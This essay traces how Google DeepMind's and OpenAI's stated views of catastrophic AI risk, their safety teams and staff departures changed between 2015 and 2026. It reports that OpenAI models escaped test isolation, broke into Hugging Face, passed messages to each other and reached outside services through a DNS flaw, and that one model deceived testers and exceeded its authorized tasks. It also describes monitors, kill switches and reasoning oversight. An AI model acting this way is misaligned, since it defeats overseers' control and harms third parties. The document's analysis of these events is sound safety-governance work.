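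The 2022 review covered only misaligned AI. The 2025 paper's main addition is misuse by malicious users, which it treats as an equally important problem. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone on the team had become less worried about misalignment. Models had become capable enough to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and Google needed a policy on this whatever its safety researchers thought about the longer term.

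The 2025 paper is also narrower because it leaves most of the social side of the risk to others. In the 2022 account, catastrophe required both a technical failure and a social one, in which people in authority ignored the warnings. This division of labour is sensible for a technical team, but a Google employee would also find it awkward to write that the people in charge of AI might not respond to warnings. Shah is still concerned about the social side. He told Wiblin that if AI speeds up research, safety research will probably keep pace but governance may not, and that he would consider working on this if he changed careers.

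The safety team's descriptions of its work are a poor guide to how its views of AI risk have changed. The team said it worked on "existential risk" in August 2024, "severe harms" by February 2025, and existential risk again in July 2026. Anyone who compared only the first two descriptions would have concluded that its early concern about existential risk was fading.

The team's research has changed more than its threat model. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team used to avoid problems that mattered to the current Gemini models, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future dangers. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because it expects today's models to resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, and partly in case those future models arrive soon. The team may have changed its approach because of what it learned, but the change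 also makes it more useful to the product, so it could equally be a response to incentives.

The team's change of direction in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is better evidence of learning. The researchers had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They tried the tool on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of the effort elsewhere. They had built part of their reputation on this work, and Google had no obvious commercial reason to want the change.

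### Growth and hiring

By its own count, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in roughly the first half of 2024. That is about 90% in total, and it brought the team to between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is included. If 90% of the team accepted the threat model at the end of 2022 but only 40% of recruits did, the model of a growing group gives a share of about 66% by mid-2024, if no one was persuaded to change their view. The share therefore depends heavily on whom the team hired.

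Early in 2025 the team told applicants that it did not expect them to have read hundreds of blog posts on alignment. It wanted people who understood the basic motivation for the work and could reason about systems that did not exist yet. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, were more direct, listing "mission alignment" first among the qualities they especially wanted. They described members as "bought into" the idea that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act. They asked applicants without relevant experience to explain why they want to move into this work, because a CV rarely shows what someone believes.

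The team therefore expects new members to share the concern, but its advertisement does not require them to accept the threat model. Somebody who feared engineered pathogens more than misaligned AI could accept all three beliefs, and Farquhar and Shah acknowledge significant disagreement on the team about the details and the best plan. They also describe how the team differs from its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example in preferring research to advocacy, and say they do this mainly to attract people who like this approach. The team is deliberately encouraging a process that, in Schneider's account of how organizations come to consist of similar people, happens largely by itself.

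The team's need for engineers, however, gives it a reason to hire people who may not share its views on AI risk. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that the hard part was now getting safety changes into Gemini, where each one can disturb any of a hundred other requirements, rather than deciding what to do. He wanted more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it". An excellent software engineer can do that without any opinion about extinction, so the team has to decide how much shared beliefs matter each time it fills such a job.

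Hiring across Google DeepMind has slowed relative to departures. Figures from the data firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), show that the company hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the most recent year went to Anthropic. The figures do not separate the safety team from the rest of the company. If the team followed the same pattern, which people leave would now affect its average view of AI risk more than in 2023.

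### Josh Engels goes to METR

Josh Engels worked on the safety team, where he studied how the later stages of training shape a model and stress-tested alignment methods, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. In September 2026 he announced on X that he had left three weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home's summary of his post, he had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he thought the risk had become too high. He was referring to the next five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

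Engels worried most about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors while alignment research falls behind. He cited recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded with each other, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. He was less worried about any single incident than about what they together implied about the reliability of increasingly independent systems. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to make recursive self-improvement safe and that the field needs more time. At METR he planned to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

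Little of this contradicts his former team. Two months earlier, Shah and Farquhar had said they took up their new work partly because near-future Gemini models might drive AI research. Engels and Shah seem to disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and perhaps about where someone worried about it should work. Shah told Wiblin that misalignment was plausible enough to justify a large effort, but that he knew of no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He said that today's models train on tasks that last a week at most, so they are more likely to learn to seek quick rewards than to form plans that take years.

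Shah's calm predates his job at DeepMind. In 2019, before he joined, he told the research group AI Impacts that he saw about a 90% chance of AI turning out safe without extra effort from people worried about the risk. The interview with Wiblin also took place nine months before Engels's post, and several of the incidents that alarmed Engels may have happened in between.

*'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that another researcher, Bilal Chughtai, resigned in the same month and warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. When the most alarmed people leave, the remaining team is calmer on average, which is the reverse of evaporative cooling. Turner, by contrast, left over the Pentagon deal. He objected to what Google was willing to do with AI that worked as intended, so his departure is little evidence of whether the team still fears AI behaving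 in ways nobody intended.

### Whether writing it down kept it alive

The main evidence that the documents preserved the threat model is that the team uses them. Shah and Farquhar report that the team's published plans have been very useful for organizing its work, and in July 2026 they still recommended the 2025 paper as the best statement of their overall vision. New members can read the argument instead of picking it up in conversation, which is how Fischer learned from Abbe at Zeiss. Without a written account, the team would also have found it harder to get misalignment into a framework that other parts of Google had to agree to.

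But the same people wrote most of the documents. Shah and Zachary Kenton worked on both the 2022 review and the 2025 paper, and Legg has sponsored the team throughout. They could have held the same views in both years without a document to preserve them. Shah has also guessed that his own opinions determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up. With that much influence, he may be the main reason the documents are consistent.

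The threat model has also been easy to keep because it rules out very little. Shah opposes firm safety commitments, which he compares to tying oneself to the mast. He told Wiblin that a few years ago many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data, and that most now want to remove them, in case a model learns to imitate a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A company that had committed to adding the papers would have been stuck with a bad policy. This is a fair argument for writing down the danger and leaving the response open. But it also lets Google DeepMind keep the threat model unchanged whatever it decides to build, whereas Abbe's statutes at Zeiss prevented the firm from entering some businesses.

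The documents are good evidence of what a stable group of senior researchers believes and weak evidence about everyone else. They probably had the most influence outside that group, on the framework and on hiring. The obvious test is to repeat the 2022 poll, with the separate ratings Krakovna wanted, and compare people who joined before the first poll with those who joined later. Krakovna had hoped other organizations would run the survey too. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she could tell nobody used it.

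## OpenAI's stated view of the risk from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's accounts of AI risk have come from founders, executives, lawyers and safety teams, two of which lasted less than eighteen months, whereas a small and stable group of researchers wrote most of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's accounts are therefore better evidence of what the company was prepared to promise than of what any one group believed. OpenAI also changed far more than Google DeepMind over the period. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco with a handful of researchers. By August 2026 it had annualized revenue of about $40 billion and was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

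### Indifferent machines and a race to build them

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, its co-founder Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, even if it did not hate them. Altman recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a second post he asked governments to regulate such machines, ideally in a way that slowed down careless developers and sped up careful ones.

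OpenAI's launch announcement, by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was vaguer. They warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, which covers both misalignment and misuse. They argued that when such AI came within reach, it would be important for a leading laboratory to put everyone's interests above its own. The founders thus justified OpenAI as a more responsible competitor, whereas by 2015 MIRI had no plans to compete with anyone.

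In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried about the last stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Together with Altman's posts, this implies a fairly complete threat model. Several laboratories approach AGI at about the same time, and each cuts short its safety work because a rival might finish first. One of them then builds a system that pursues the wrong goal and is too capable for anyone to stop. This last step depends on Altman's posts, because the Charter never describes how AGI would cause harm. The Charter also mentions a second danger, that AGI might "unduly concentrate power".

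To address the race, OpenAI made an unusual commitment in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not specify who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, so it could decline by saying the rival did not qualify.

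The same document committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI feared a race, but its founding text gave it reasons to speed up by insisting that it be among the leaders. Staying there also required money. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company concluded that progress came mainly from computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned, believing that this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI affected the world.

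### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a check on its own incentives. It also promised to operate as if the risks were existential.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which worked on the founding threat model more directly than any other group in the company's history. OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and said it had no way to steer such a system or prevent it from going rogue. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it with large amounts of computing power.

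OpenAI wanted machine-learning experts to work on aligning superintelligence "even if they're not already working on alignment", in a passage that The Decoder quoted. OpenAI argued that this was basically a machine-learning problem, so skill mattered more than prior conviction. In the model of a growing group, this kind of hiring should dilute a founding view. But a team with such an explicit purpose may have been better placed than the rest of the company to persuade its recruits.

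OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, so the pledge would shrink as a share of its total as it acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, the 20 pledged units would be 1.25% of the 1,600 it had by July 2027. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised allocation. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both of its leaders resigned.

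The law professor Peter Salib took this as proof that OpenAI had changed its mind. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he argued that a company which had recently described its work as an existential threat could not responsibly disband the team dealing with that threat, however much it had learned in ten months. He suspected that OpenAI was "simply beginning to act like a normal company". The broken pledge is strong evidence that it was acting like one, because OpenAI's other teams needed the same computing power to build products. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's beliefs had changed, because executives can think a danger is real and still put off paying for the research each time a product deadline comes up.

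OpenAI continued with a broader version of the team's plan after the team ended. The 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher. In 2026 Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, as the first of the company's three priorities. This researcher would also speed up the development of more capable systems.

### From a single moment to a series of steps

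In March 2025 OpenAI explicitly revised its founding threat model. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when systems that solved toy problems would give way to systems that changed the world. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

What counts as being careful depends on how AGI arrives. If it arrives suddenly, developers get little practice and should treat even weak systems with great caution. If it arrives gradually, they can release each system, watch what goes wrong and use what they learn to make the next one safer. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". It gave GPT-2 as an example of the older attitude, because it initially withheld that language model in 2019 over concerns that people might use it maliciously.

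Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the text but objected to this example, Fortune (2025) reported. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and pointed out that OpenAI had published the model in stages, sharing what it learned each time, so the release was already iterative deployment. He also worried that the new text put the burden of proof on people who wanted to be careful. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quoted the passage at the time as calling the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The version on OpenAI's website has "outsized" instead, so the company seems to have softened the wording.

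OpenAI had some evidence for the change, since its models had improved in steps that people could observe and adapt to. It also had a commercial interest, because iterative deployment makes selling a product part of the safety plan. The dispute over GPT-2 is relevant because, if OpenAI had learned from experience, it should be able to describe that experience accurately.

Iterative deployment has another weakness, which became obvious in July 2026. A system can do damage before its developer releases it, when the developer has no experience with users to learn from.

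In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a separate set of rules for dangerous capabilities. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It made other abilities that matter for loss of control, such as a model copying itself or undermining safeguards, subjects for further research, so the rules still covered the founders' original fear but more narrowly.

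The revised version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

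The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The Charter had treated a careful rival's progress as a reason to stop competing. The framework's rule applies to careless rivals, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but only the framework's rule has much practical use to a company that thinks its rivals are careless.

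In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Any statements in it about loss of control may therefore reflect legal requirements rather than OpenAI's own view of the risk.

### The mission in the tax filings

As a charity, OpenAI's non-profit had to describe its mission in its annual tax return. The wording has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects every version from 2016 to 2024.

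| Tax years | On safety | On money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Help the world build safe AI | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself | Unchanged |
| 2022–2023 | The same, and build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

According to the texts listed in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), the mission statements in OpenAI's filings did not include the word "safely" until 2022. All the earlier ones referred to safe AI. Gioino nevertheless reported that "safely" had been in every filing before the last.

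In its 2024 filing, OpenAI says in one sentence that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI reused old wording rather than inventing a weaker version. But the Charter follows the mission with a sentence about building "safe and beneficial AGI" and several paragraphs of commitments, all of which the filing omits.

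Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it signals that profit now has priority over safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety now that their mission omits it. OpenAI said the wording had changed "to serve the same goal". The timing supports Ebrahim's view. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured as a more conventional company, without a cap on investors' profits. It filed the new wording in November 2025, after the restructuring had left the non-profit with a 26% stake and removed the cap, which OpenAI had presented in 2023 as protection against reckless deployment.

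OpenAI's *Our Principles*, published in April 2026, seemed to continue the trend. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared it with the Charter and concluded that the company had become less concerned with AGI and more with giving everyone access to AI. Altman wrote that month that AGI had a "ring of power" quality that made people do crazy things, and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring. The Charter had also expressed fear of concentrated power, but this fear was now much more prominent than fear of AI itself.

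OpenAI's April principles did not include the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, but the Charter, with that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In the principles, OpenAI also anticipated working with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". Five months after the principles came out, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for international coordination to slow AI down.

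### Teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI created a mission alignment team on 25 September 2024 to promote its stated mission, and had disbanded it by February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to keep the company faithful to its purpose rather than to do technical research on making models behave as intended, so its closure is weak evidence about alignment research. But the closure left OpenAI without a group whose main task was to ask whether the company still served the mission, just after its legal structure had changed.

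The August 2026 reorganization affected more of the practical work. The Preparedness team had assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and developed ways to prevent them. CTech, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and split its duties among existing groups, with cybersecurity and biological risk going to different ones. Brockman, by then the company's president, said that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

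This is a respectable reason, because a separate team can write excellent reports that the engineers ignore. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have also moved closer to the product teams. Critics noticed that OpenAI's team had disappeared soon after OpenAI's models attacked another company, and while OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing. One person told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that OpenAI was not paying enough attention.

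Dividing the work by type of hazard also creates a problem for the founding threat model. A cybersecurity group will look for models that can break into computers, and a biology group for models that can help with a pathogen. A model that pursues its own aims might do either or neither, so someone still has to be responsible for the aims. OpenAI's later safeguards explicitly cover misaligned behaviour, which suggests that work on the subject continued after the reorganization. Whether anyone can now delay a model that a product group wants to release depends on who has authority over the schedule, which can't be determined from an organization chart.

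### The incidents and pauses of 2026

OpenAI called a July 2026 incident a "warning shot". During a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into part of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a research model OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. It also says that agents meant to work separately left messages for one another on an internal server for software packages and reached the internet through the same server.

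A second concern followed on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it did intend to release, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. This figure measures something different from the 20% in the Superalignment pledge, and it describes computing power OpenAI had already begun to use.

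In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* five days later.

The next failure came on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise found a flaw in the system that translates domain names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

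Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI's later account dates the pause from 20 September. If that is right, OpenAI stopped training before the disclosure and announced the pause only after the story was out. The order matters because a company that stops before outsiders know about a problem is responding to something other than bad publicity.

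OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had shown more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

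The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The aim is a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make one as rigorous as theirs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought these measures together. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so alignment matters more. OpenAI treats this step as a large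 change in risk, even though no customer has seen the model yet.

A central system that OpenAI calls the Control Room can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. A fast switch alone would not have prevented the delay in September, because people still have to decide to use it. But the design assumes that a model may work against the company training it, which is much closer to the fear in Altman's 2015 posts than to the optimistic gradualism of March 2025.

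### Founding belief or damage control

A company with no theory of superintelligence would have done much of this. If its software had broken into another firm, it would have tightened its network and brought in outside investigators, as OpenAI did with the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also had a listing to protect and lawmakers to satisfy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but a company would say so whether or not it was true.

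OpenAI's conduct before July is the best evidence that the founding view had faded in practice. Its monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools, and agents in a hacking test shared a server that had a route to the internet. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. There are good reasons to test a model that way, but they are also reasons to isolate it better than usual. People who seriously expected a capable system to escape would have designed the test with that risk in mind.

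Other evidence, from before the incidents, suggests that OpenAI's early view of the risk survived. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published eight months before the breach, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself. The pauses of 2026 were therefore consistent with thinking that OpenAI had already published.

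An engineering decision from September 2024 is stronger evidence of OpenAI's concern about risk than its statements alone. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length in words before answering, it hid that reasoning from users. Pachocki says that showing the reasoning would have put the company under pressure to train it to look good, and that a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. OpenAI has since tried to keep the reasoning free of such training so that staff can monitor it. He admits that a secondary reason for hiding it was to stop rivals from copying the model, and OpenAI mentioned both monitoring and competitive advantage at the time. Still, a company worried only about rivals would have had no reason to avoid training the hidden reasoning.

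The Preparedness Framework also committed OpenAI to safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so some of the delay to Astra followed from a rule OpenAI had written before anything went wrong. That rule concerned cyberattack capability and would have applied even to a perfectly obedient model. It shows that OpenAI kept a promise about dangerous capabilities, but is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI still feared disobedient machines.

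In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki worries, like MIRI and DeepMind's safety team, that training may not give a system the right values. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them. He doubts that any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, so someone other than a founder now holds this view at the top of the company. He may not have learned it there, since many researchers elsewhere reached similar conclusions in the same years.

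OpenAI has kept both its founders' fear of AI and their reason for racing to build it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he doubts that speeding up is the right choice for researchers collectively. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. The two statements are barely compatible, and only because of the word "fully". Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills, including some the company had previously declined to support, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason for reconsidering.

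The founding threat model seems to have persisted among OpenAI's leaders but lost much of its influence over budgets and test environments, until the incidents restored some of it. Internal records from before July 2026 could be used to check this. If engineers proposed stricter isolation because models might escape, and managers refused because of the cost, then some staff still held the belief but it did not determine decisions. If nobody proposed stricter isolation, the belief had probably faded among the people running the tests.

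A comparison with Meta would also help, because its models reportedly behaved in similar ways but its founders set out to build a social network and had no account of AI catastrophe to pass on. If Meta also held back its largest training runs and shelved a model for deceiving its testers, OpenAI's founding would explain very little. If Meta only repaired its network, the founding view would look more important, though differences in the incidents' severity would complicate the comparison.

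An expensive decision that OpenAI made without a prior incident or public scrutiny would also be informative. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was responding to a test result and not an attack on anyone. But it did so during the most intense public scrutiny in its history. OpenAI has since let in assessors from four outside organizations, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their arrangements include discussions with employees. They could find out whether models still fail reviews once press coverage declines.

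The Charter's clause would be the most demanding test. OpenAI has never publicly invoked it, although Pachocki expects AI to drive an increasing share of its own development within a few years, and CTech reported higher revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI. At a staff meeting, Altman instead raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A joint pause might slow the race more than helping one competitor win it would. It would also require much less of OpenAI, which would keep its place among the leaders.

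## The safety-staff departures of 2024

In 2024 OpenAI closed both of its teams working on long-term AI risk, and most of the people who had led that work resigned, including two of the company's founders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. OpenAI also more than doubled its staff over roughly the same period, so both departures and hiring reduced the share of staff most likely to hold the company's early views of AI risk. The available figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed, and many of those who left publicly explained why.

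### The board crisis of November 2023

The resignations followed a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company fired him in November 2023, but pressure from investors and employees brought him back within days. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that Sutskever, who was chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal and that the board chose him to tell Altman. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, the directors who had fired Altman were mostly technical and academic people, and their replacements came from technology and business.

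It is unclear whether the crisis was a dispute about AI risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted Altman out, later said he had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes. Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time of the crisis, testified in 2026 that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A director could have objected to either behavior without having an opinion about superintelligence. But the outcome clearly weakened the safety-focused side. Peter Salib noted in Lawfare that the safety-focused directors ended up losing their positions instead of Altman.

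During the crisis, about 738 of 770 employees signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Sutskever signed, but Quartz found that several safety staff who later quit had either not signed or signed late. A signature is poor evidence of someone's views on AI risk, since an employee who feared superintelligence might still have signed to keep the company from collapsing. Some of those who didn't sign may also have been away that weekend. Still, holding out when 96% of colleagues had signed suggests that some safety staff distrusted the leadership months before they left.

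### Who left and what they said

William Saunders, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in February 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April. On his forum profile, Kokotajlo gives his reason for leaving OpenAI as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the company's exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which suggests that his concern was sincere.

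Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, announced their resignations on 14 May. Hetzner (2024) reports in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever called the company's path "nothing short of miraculous" and was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned".

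Three days later, Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. About 25 people were still on the team, according to Kahn, and OpenAI moved them to other jobs.

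Friendly farewells from this period are hard to interpret. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning that this restriction existed. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman said that he had not known about the share provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Sutskever's praise may have been sincere, but he wrote it while the old terms were still in force.

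Schulman left in August. According to The Decoder, he had been due to take over Leike's role, so OpenAI had lost three leaders of its alignment work in three months. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research at Anthropic. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his statement that he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research and that the company's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in it.

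Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for AGI, announced his resignation on 23 October after more than six years there. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He considered it a separate question whether the company was on course to be ready in time.

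When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage was transferring some projects to the new mission alignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded too, in early 2026, according to Platformer.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, left after the team closed. She testified about it in May 2026, called by Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to an account of the trial on SarkariForms, she said about half the team had left the company. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

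Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and long-term AI systems, announced his own departure in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He wrote that even a laboratory that truly wanted to be responsible faced rivals who could cut corners to catch up. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had warned of almost exactly this race. Adler still held the founding threat model and thought it was coming true.

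### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by late August 2024, a loss of about 47%. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout.

Kokotajlo had left the company four months earlier, so his count depended on what he knew about former colleagues. The number who left is fairly easy to believe. Goldman names ten of them, including Sutskever and Leike, and adding Kokotajlo himself, Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information, would make thirteen.

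The starting figure of 30 is less certain. Kahn's sources said about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team alone in May, after both of its leaders and several researchers had left. This is hard to reconcile with 30 for the whole company unless Kokotajlo was using a narrower definition of AGI safety. If the starting number was 40, the 14 departures would be 35%.

The count also excludes new hires and staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, but it is unclear how he classified them. People could also leave safety work without resigning. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning.

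Turnover across OpenAI as a whole appears to have been low, which makes the loss of 47% more remarkable. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reports that a data firm checked public employment records for 702 people whose names appeared on the letter supporting Altman. Only 41 of them, or 6%, had left by September 2024. That is well below the average of 13% a year in the Stanford study of young technology firms.

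People who signed the letter of support were presumably happier than those who didn't, so 6% may be too low for the company as a whole. But even if all 68 employees missing from that copy of the letter had also left, turnover across the original 770 would have been only 14%, less than a third of the rate Kokotajlo reported for AGI safety staff. Some departures don't appear in public records, but a great many would have to be missing to close that gap.

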